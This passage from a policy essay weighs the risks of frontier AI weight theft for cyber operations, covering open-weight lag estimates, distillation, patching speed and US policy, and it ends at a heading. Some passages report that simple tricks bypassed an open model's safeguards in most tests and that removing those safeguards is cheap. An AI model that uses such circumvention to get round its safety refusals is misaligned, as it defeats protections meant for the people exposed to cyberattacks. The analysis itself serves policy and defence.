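Even if only a state could steal the weights, criminals might still end up with them, as they did with EternalBlue. Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, is a more recent example of a powerful tool changing hands. According to SecurityWeek, Google's analysts first saw a customer of a commercial surveillance company use it, and then a suspected Russian espionage group targeting Ukrainians. The security company iVerify describes it as a state-quality kit that criminals now also use for mass attacks.

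Weights stolen by a state would be less likely than exploits to spread through use. An attacker who uses an exploit risks letting the victim capture it, but can use a model without the weights leaving the attacker's servers. For criminals to get the weights, somebody would have to steal them again, sell them or share them. The criminals would then need enough computing power to run the model or a smaller version distilled from it. The state would also have reasons to prevent a leak, because it could arm the state's rivals, encourage attacks on its own companies and expose the original theft.

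If a frontier model's weights leaked, the harm could last longer than that from a leaked exploit kit. The Coruna exploit kit works only on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1, so updating protects people from it. A leaked model could search the later versions for new flaws. Victims might not know that the model was responsible. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, and the same would be true of leaked weights. Criminals would gain less from the leak if they could already download an equally good model.

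A criminal could also steal a model's weights and sell them to a state. Peter Williams stole exploits and sold them to a broker that served the Russian government. An intelligence service might likewise pay a gang or a dishonest employee more for copied weights than other criminals could.

### Which protections stop which attackers

Security at SL3 would stop most gangs and dishonest employees from taking the weights, which would also make it harder for states to buy them from thieves. The much more expensive measures at SL4 and SL5 are mainly for stopping major powers. Their value depends on how much those powers would gain from the weights, and on the chance that a stolen model would later reach weaker states and criminals.

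Customer checks and monitoring are aimed at lone attackers, gangs and weaker states that rent their models. These attackers can get around the checks through illegal resellers like those the NCSC describes. A major power with good models of its own can ignore both the checks and the monitoring.

Limits on the release of open weights would affect all four groups, but could not recall models that people have already downloaded. The ARTEX case is discouraging because the software kept spreading after it disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Bahrami and colleagues also doubt that governments can cut off the supply now that open-weight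 models are so common, and want minimum security standards for private companies instead.

Basic security measures protect against anyone who relies on familiar weaknesses, including states that use free tools. The NCSC believes such measures would have prevented nearly everything it saw this autumn. Basic security offers less to a foreign ministry that has already installed its patches and secured its accounts, because a rival could use a stolen model to find flaws that nobody has patched.

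## How long a stolen model would stay ahead

A stolen model gives its holder an edge only until someone publishes an equally good one that anyone can download. Comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which come from Chinese companies, gives a rough idea of how long that takes, though the answer depends on the skill compared.

### Kimi K3 in July

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Before it published them, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

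On ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for known Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The best closed models scored 76.2% overall, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, which the benchmark credits. It did not gain full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. On AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5.

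The previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model a little closer to the leaders. At the end of 2025, every public model scored zero on Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. Closed models first completed some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could do the same by the summer. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 had enough security knowledge but was worse than the closed models at keeping a long operation on course and recovering from setbacks.

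Epoch AI stresses that finding flaws is a separate skill, and the closed models' lead in that skill had largely disappeared by June. According to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, security researchers judged that GLM-5.2 could already match the latest American models at finding bugs, though not at other tasks. By July, a thief would therefore have gained most from a closed model's ability to write exploits and carry out long attacks.

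### The forecast for November

IAPS predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview by November 2026. Z.ai announced a serious candidate, GLM-5.3, in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. In Z.ai's own tests, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

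GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score while using the same base model, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai therefore made most of the gain in about two months through further training.

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had failed every task.

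One Anthropic researcher also ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and used them to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

On exploit writing, then, Chinese developers met IAPS's forecast about two months early. The evidence that they have caught up is weaker for long operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it trailed the leading models. By August, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model, so a rival that had caught up with it still trailed the best one.

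Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying free Chinese models as dangerous. CAISI, which has no such interest, had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. A month is too short to learn much about espionage, but the lack of any such link is some evidence against predictions of immediate havoc.

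### Moonshot's attempt to hold back

In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. This time it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

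Removing the material most relevant to one hacking test lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score modestly, from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That was still 48 points higher than Kimi K3's score of 33%.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more of the later, practice-based training. The new model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, narrowly behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carlini and colleagues had attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and Moonshot's experience fits that explanation. If that explanation is right, a developer can't get close to the leaders in coding without also getting close to them in hacking, and voluntary restraint will lengthen the lead only slightly.

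### The gap in months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* converts such scores into an estimate of time by matching each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. It found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber, but six months behind in overall ability. A newer estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

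| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploit writing | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The leading closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |

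The last two rows give conflicting results for the same model. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits and less good at other things in the index. If so, a stolen model's lead would be shorter for an intelligence service that mainly wanted exploits than for one that wanted an agent to run whole campaigns.

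AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the gap in task length may have been larger in the spring.

### What a few months are worth

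These gaps run from one release date to another, but a thief's lead starts only when the stolen model is working:

useful lead = open-weight gap − months from release to theft − months to get the model working

Suppose the gap is six months and the thief needs one month to set the model up.

| When the thief copies the weights | Useful lead |
|---|---|
| Two months before release | 7 months |
| On the day of release | 5 months |
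| Three months after release | 2 months |
| Five months after release | None |

The most valuable weights to steal are therefore those of models not yet released, such as the ones that found the weaknesses in encryption.

Five months is a long time in cyber operations, given that XBOW built its Chrome exploit in six days. A spy would also keep any access gained through exploits after the stolen model had lost its lead. Mandiant's median time to detect an espionage intrusion is 122 days, so a spy who broke in on the last day of the lead would have an even chance of remaining undetected four months later. Even after detection, the spy would still have any data already copied.

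Attackers can use much shorter periods than that. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model turned them into attacks that worked on six recent releases. A web page using these attacks could read a visitor's files and saved passwords. The experiment supports the case for guarding weights by showing that short delays are exploitable, but it also weakens that case because it used a model that nobody needs to steal.

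A five-month lead may still be too short to justify the most expensive protection. At the $60 million a year in the earlier illustration, it would be worth $25 million to the thief, while IFP's proposed programme to reach SL5 would cost tens of billions. Market prices may greatly understate a state's gain, but they would have to understate it by a factor of several hundred for preventing one theft to justify that cost.

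A spy with lasting access to a developer's network could take each new model as it appeared and stay ahead of open-weight models indefinitely. Protecting current models would also protect later ones, whose theft could cause harm well beyond hacking. A thief that was an AI developer could train the stolen model further and might stay ahead even after an open-weight model matched the original. With a lead this short, much of the benefit of protection probably comes from preventing repeated theft and from delaying a single theft until the model's lead has shrunk.

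### Distillation, resold access and stolen findings

A rival that wants to catch up without stealing the weights can distil the model by training its own model on the original's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory about distillation that named six Chinese companies. White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and had access to export-controlled chips (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

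If Kratsios is right that Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable, distillation seems to transfer little hacking skill. Fable was one of the best models available, yet Kimi K3 completed no exploit on ExploitBench. A likely reason is that a distiller can copy only the answers a model gives, and a model with strong safeguards refuses to write exploits. Someone with the weights could remove the refusals before distilling the model. But GLM-5.3's rapid progress shows that distillation isn't a reliable guide to how fast rivals will improve, because they may be learning to hack through their own training.

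A rival that buys access through a reseller, or obtains it by deception, gets the newest released model without delay, but with its safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product in this study, and attackers had got past the safeguards on older versions of Claude. Even so, an attacker increasingly has to choose between the newest models with safeguards and slightly older ones without them. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, according to Vonk.

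A spy could also steal a list of the vulnerabilities found with the model instead of the weights. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 by September. A list of those not yet patched would be far smaller than the weights and would need no special hardware. The spy would still have to turn the vulnerabilities into exploits, but GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures this skill. For a single operation, a spy with a good open-weight model might well prefer the list to the weights.

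### Chips, software and people

The size of Kimi K3 gives some idea of the hardware a thief would need to run a stolen model. Forkast (2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, stored in 1.4 terabytes of files. An Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would hold the weights, with a few more for the model's working data. Closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but a model several times larger than Kimi K3 would still fit on a few dozen such chips, which almost any government could obtain.

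Running costs would not stop a modest operation either. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token attempt by Opus 4.6 to attack its simulated networks. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much, as IAPS estimates, a thousand attempts would cost about $425,000 at customer prices.

Computing power becomes a limit when a state wants to search all the software its rivals use for vulnerabilities, or attack thousands of networks at once. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. That is probably still more than enough for an intelligence service with a list of chosen targets. But chips running a stolen model cannot also train or serve China's own models, so a very large campaign would slow the Chinese companies trying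 to catch up.

A shortage of chips would also lower the quality of each attempt, though not drastically. In UK AISI's tests, using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so a thief limited to a tenth of the tokens would keep at least 63% of the performance. Extra computing can't always make up for a weaker model, however. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of AISI's network with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

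The software a thief would need around the model is becoming easier to find. KrASIA notes that the coding test FrontierSWE ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, so software that Anthropic built for its own models works with a competitor's. Free attack tools such as ARTEX are another starting point. An intelligence service that already runs an open-weight model inside its own attack system could swap in the stolen model, and its operators would already know how to supervise the work. It might get the stolen model working in days, while a less experienced thief could take months and lose that much of the lead.

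## Whether giving defenders the capability removes its value

In April 2026, after fixing 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, Mozilla announced that defenders finally had a chance to win. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the reasoning. Attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Automated tools missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, and there were never enough experts to read all of it. But an attacker could have a few experts spend months looking for one flaw. Browser makers therefore gave up on eliminating exploits and tried to make them too expensive for most attackers.

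Mozilla thinks models remove this advantage by making expert discovery cheap. A software maker can search its own code before anyone else does, and each patch makes an exploit useless to everyone who holds it. Mozilla doubts that later models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, because a top human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen so far. It concludes that "the defects are finite". If that is right, the more defenders use such models, the less a thief could do with a stolen one. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

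### Programmes that put models in defenders' hands

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. According to IAPS, the company committed $100 million in usage credits, mostly for large technology companies, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. If every search cost the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, the credits would pay for 5,000 searches. Davison (2026) reports about 50 initial partners in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

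The partners mainly search their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic surveyed only some partners, so the real total may be much higher. It gave no figure for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

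In October Anthropic widened a second programme, which lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer safeguards. It tested the safeguards on Opus 5.5 with 50 attack tasks. They blocked all 50 for ordinary customers and 46 for teams with access meant for purely defensive work. They blocked none for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and the model completed 34 of the tasks. A spy who got into such a team's account would have the model's full attacking ability without stealing the weights, though Anthropic could still monitor the account and close it.

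OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted defenders models with looser controls. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber suggested fixes for the Firefox flaws it found. The model also wrote 948 working exploits for Linux.

Software makers have reported a surge in security fixes. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox through 2025, then 423 in April 2026, according to Willison. Google fixed a record 429 in Chrome in June. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations published, and found more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before Mythos Preview. Large companies usually publish a flaw along with its patch, so the count is good evidence that they are fixing flaws as well as finding them. Part of the rise may be due to more people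 looking for flaws.

### How many flaws makers have patched

Repairs are much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found there, and Openwall (2026) recorded some of the first ones in May.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
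| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. A few of the unpatched reports will be false alarms that need no patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Almost 33,000 candidates had not reached maintainers. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so most of those they didn't review are probably real bugs too.

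Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought it was suspicious that so few flaws had patches. Anthropic had explained in May that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had barely begun, that it missed unannounced patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

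By November the 90 days had run out for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share could be a little higher, since Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

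*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 fixes, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that figure. It comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which seems to be incomplete, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The figure of 629 is probably closer to the true number.

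VulnCheck also took about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as two of its own entries for the same bug. Better evidence of rediscovery comes from an earlier audit by VulnCheck's researcher, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which found 18 flaws that makers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes another case, in which AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. Such overlap supports Mozilla's argument, since a thief's exploit can stop working even if the model's owner never reports the flaw.

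Many of the flaws are less serious than they first appear. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, and VulnCheck knows of attacks on just two of the 442. That low number could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that patches came before the attacks. It also excludes any undetected use by intelligence services. However, Google's own analysis found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*).

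Glasswing's head start lasted only until GLM-5.3 arrived in August. Garrity reports that in early September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and 421 patches, so makers had patched less than 2% of the candidates.

This is also a problem for an owner who hopes to limit the damage from a theft by getting flaws fixed before the thief can use them. Glasswing was close to a test of this approach, and fixing the flaws in open-source software has already taken longer than a stolen model would probably stay ahead.

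### One flaw from discovery to installation

More than 100,000 websites use Ghost, an open-source program for publishing articles and newsletters. In February 2026 Claude found a critical flaw in it that let outsiders read a site's database and take over the site. The dates come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* and SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites*.

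| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude finds the flaw, Anthropic reports it and Ghost replies | 15 February | |
| Ghost's developers finish the fix | 16 February | 1 day |
| Ghost releases a version that includes it | 19 February | 3 days |
| The Chinese security company Qianxin starts seeing hacked sites | Early May | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic publishes the details | 3 June | About 4 weeks |

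Ghost's developers released the new version very quickly, but site owners then went a long time without installing it. Qianxin found more than 700 hacked sites, including Harvard and Oxford sites, and most of the owners it warned did not reply. Security Affairs' *Ghost CMS flaw abused to push ClickFix attacks on hundreds of sites* quotes Qianxin's conclusion that many users had not updated in time.

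One of the attackers' files was dated 16 February, the day of the fix. Such dates are easy to fake, but nobody has reported earlier attacks, so the attackers probably learned of the flaw from the fix. If so, the discovery protected owners who updated but endangered those who didn't. The 700 sites are less than 1% of Ghost's users, though Qianxin may have missed some.

Before 15 February, a thief with a stolen model might have found the same flaw and used it on any Ghost site running an affected version. Within weeks, the patch removed most of the flaw's value to such a thief. Some sites stayed vulnerable, but the flaw was now public, so attackers no longer needed a model to find it.

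### How long owners have to install a patch

IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The figures come from Zero Day Clock, a tracking site that matched 3,529 flaws with exploits. The average leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it overstates the danger from a typical flaw.

The size of the fall is also doubtful. If the site groups flaws by year of disclosure, attackers have had eight years to exploit those from 2018 but only days or weeks to exploit those from April 2026. Suppose attackers exploit half of each year's flaws within a day and the other half after two years. The average for 2018 would be about a year, but the average for April 2026 would be a day at most, because the slower exploits would not have happened yet. The average would fall sharply even though attackers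 had not sped up.

IAPS also describes the measure in one place as the time to a working exploit and in another as the time to confirmed exploitation, which usually comes later. Mandiant measured from the patch date instead, and found that exploitation in 2025 came on average a week before the patch. Most of the fall happened before models were much good at writing exploits, so AI cannot be the main cause.

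The time attackers have to exploit a fix before users receive it is still probably shrinking. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack, and Mozilla has seen signs of this too, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often since September. A shorter release cycle leaves attackers less time between a fix appearing in the code and reaching users.

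Industrial operators cannot keep up with that pace. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by TXOne Networks, which sells industrial security products. Only 15% installed patches monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Nearly half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared stopping their equipment.

An operator that patches once a month waits 15 days on average to install a new patch, and one that patches every three months waits about 45. Even if attackers needed ten times the reported 20 hours, or a little over eight days, they would usually have a working exploit before the operator installed the patch. But many industrial machines are not reachable from the internet, so an attacker with a working exploit would still need a way to reach them.

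### The cost of hurrying

Operators have good reason to be careful, because a bad patch can stop a working system. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

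Only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to hurried patching. The director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. One case out of five is weak evidence of a trend, but the NSA has more security expertise than almost any hospital or water company. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that month of more outages if companies mishandle the many newly found flaws.

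Patching also takes people away from other work. Security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何. Mozilla got its AI models free from Anthropic and OpenAI and employs engineers to act on the findings, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may have neither free models nor paid staff.

Besides finding flaws, models can write patches, which should ease the shortage. But The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Somebody still has to review and test each patch, and owners still have to install it.

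### Are the flaws running out?

If a program has a finite number of flaws, repeated searches should eventually find fewer. Firefox is the best test of this, and the evidence so far is unclear. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reports that at the end of September, five months after the release with Mythos Preview's 271 fixes, Mozilla listed another 76 flaws and rated nearly half of them critical. In October it fixed 167 more, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits to OpenAI's tools, though OpenAI claimed only 81 for GPT-6 Cyber.

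Newer models may be finding flaws that Mythos Preview missed, or programmers may have added new ones since April. Mozilla also used to group some flaws under one entry and now lists each separately. The counts therefore can't show whether few flaws remain in Firefox, and Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

The number of flaws is finite only for code that stays the same. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that if AI writes more of a program, the code could outgrow human understanding and its flaws could become harder to find. Woodward and Rogoyski describe people with little programming skill using AI to write software that ends up in company systems. Defenders reduce the total number of flaws only if they remove them faster than new code adds them.

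Defenders may not need to find every flaw, though. An attack on a browser or phone often needs a separate flaw to get past each of several barriers. Suppose there are three barriers, each with ten usable flaws, and any combination of one flaw per barrier works. An attacker could choose among 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If defenders fixed 80% of the flaws at each barrier, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 would remain, a fall of more than 99%. An attacker needs just one of the eight, but finding it would take more searching, and a patch for any of its three flaws would break it.

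### What a stolen model keeps on different targets

Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-resourced defenders to gain from AI while organisations with old systems and little money fall further behind. A stolen model's remaining value depends heavily on which of these groups the thief wants to attack.

| Target | Who installs the fix | How defence is doing | What a stolen model would still offer |
|---|---|---|---|
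| Cloud services | The provider, once for all customers | Can win, since the provider can search its own code and repair it the same day | Little, as the thief usually has no copy of the code and stolen passwords may be easier |
| Browsers and recent phones | The maker, mostly through automatic updates | Can win, at a high cost in engineers' time | A few difficult exploits that may last only weeks, but open valuable targets |
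| Software that owners run themselves, such as Ghost | Each owner | Good where owners update, poor elsewhere | Zero-days until the patch, then no advantage over attackers without a model |
| Industrial equipment | The operator, often during a planned shutdown | Lags by months | Exploits that may work for years |
| Unsupported software | Nobody | Has lost, unless the owner replaces or isolates it | New flaws that stay open, alongside old ones that anyone can use |

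For browsers and phones, a stolen model's value depends above all on whether defenders have a better one. If Google and Mozilla have searched their code with a newer model, the thief will mostly find flaws those companies have already fixed. If the stolen model is unreleased, defenders may not have used it yet. Developers could make that less likely by giving software makers access earlier, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but each additional user adds an account that a spy might break into.

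Defenders who miss a flaw can also use models to catch intruders who get in through it. A spy who used a stolen model to get past a browser's defences would still have to avoid detection afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that monitor networks for customers say AI has cut the time needed to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, though these companies have an interest in saying so because they sell the service. IBM found in 2024 that organisations making heavy use of security AI saved over $2 million per breach on average, though these organisations may also have been better run in other ways.

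Stealing a model adds little to an attacker's ability to exploit unsupported software, even though exploits last longest there. Such software has plenty of flaws for a freely available model to find too, and attackers often need only the published flaws that nobody will patch.

Defensive use of AI has so far reduced a stolen model's value least for attacks on industrial equipment. IAPS noted in April that makers of such equipment, including Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, appeared to be missing from Glasswing, though some may have joined since. Few people have looked for flaws in the more unusual systems, so a frontier model might find some that nobody else knows about. A state preparing for wartime sabotage would want exploits that still work years later, and slow patching makes it likely that they would.

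The thief would have to obtain the equipment's software and then reach the machines. Operators who cannot patch quickly can still make the machines harder to reach. In Monterrey, a login that Claude could not get past kept the attacker away from the water utility's equipment.

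## What governments have written and ordered

By 2023, governments had identified hacking as a danger of frontier AI, before models were very good at it. They have done much less to prevent theft of the weights. Since June 2026, the US government has mainly tried to control who may use the most capable models.

### American orders and rules before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order gives three examples of serious risks that "dual-use foundation models" might pose. One is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. Companies that trained such models had to tell the government who possessed the weights and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them.

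The order linked hacking ability to the security of weights, but it only required companies to report their security measures, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. Until officials wrote a better test, the reporting duty also depended on how much computing power was used to train a model rather than how well the model could hack. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

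Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 addressed both hacking and espionage. It told the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to test whether models could "aid offensive cyber operations" or help make biological and chemical weapons, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2024) adds that the institute had to test at least two frontier models before release, with the developers' consent, and that the NSA had 120 days to build its own capacity to run rapid classified tests.

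On theft, the memorandum made it government policy to protect American AI companies from foreign intelligence services and to help them where necessary. Steidler's *White House Memorandum on Advancing U.S. AI Leadership* describes this as doubling down on guarding critical technologies against espionage. Of the documents before 2026, the memorandum comes closest to the case for state protection. But it sought to guard AI to preserve America's general lead, not to keep a hacking tool from rivals, and it set no security standard that companies had to meet.

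In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for close allies. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The White House announcement listed "supporting powerful offensive cyber operations" among the dangers, alongside mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction.

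An export rule restricts the owner of the weights, but thieves would ignore it. The rule might still have reduced theft a little by keeping copies out of badly secured foreign data centres. It did not, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Some lawyers describe it as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, companies do not have to follow it.

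The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it as a call to remove onerous regulations. But the plan also warned that powerful models might pose "novel national security risks" in areas such as cyberattacks. It told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers on protecting their innovations from hackers and disloyal employees, again without setting a standard. It also encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models.

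### Europe's code and California's law

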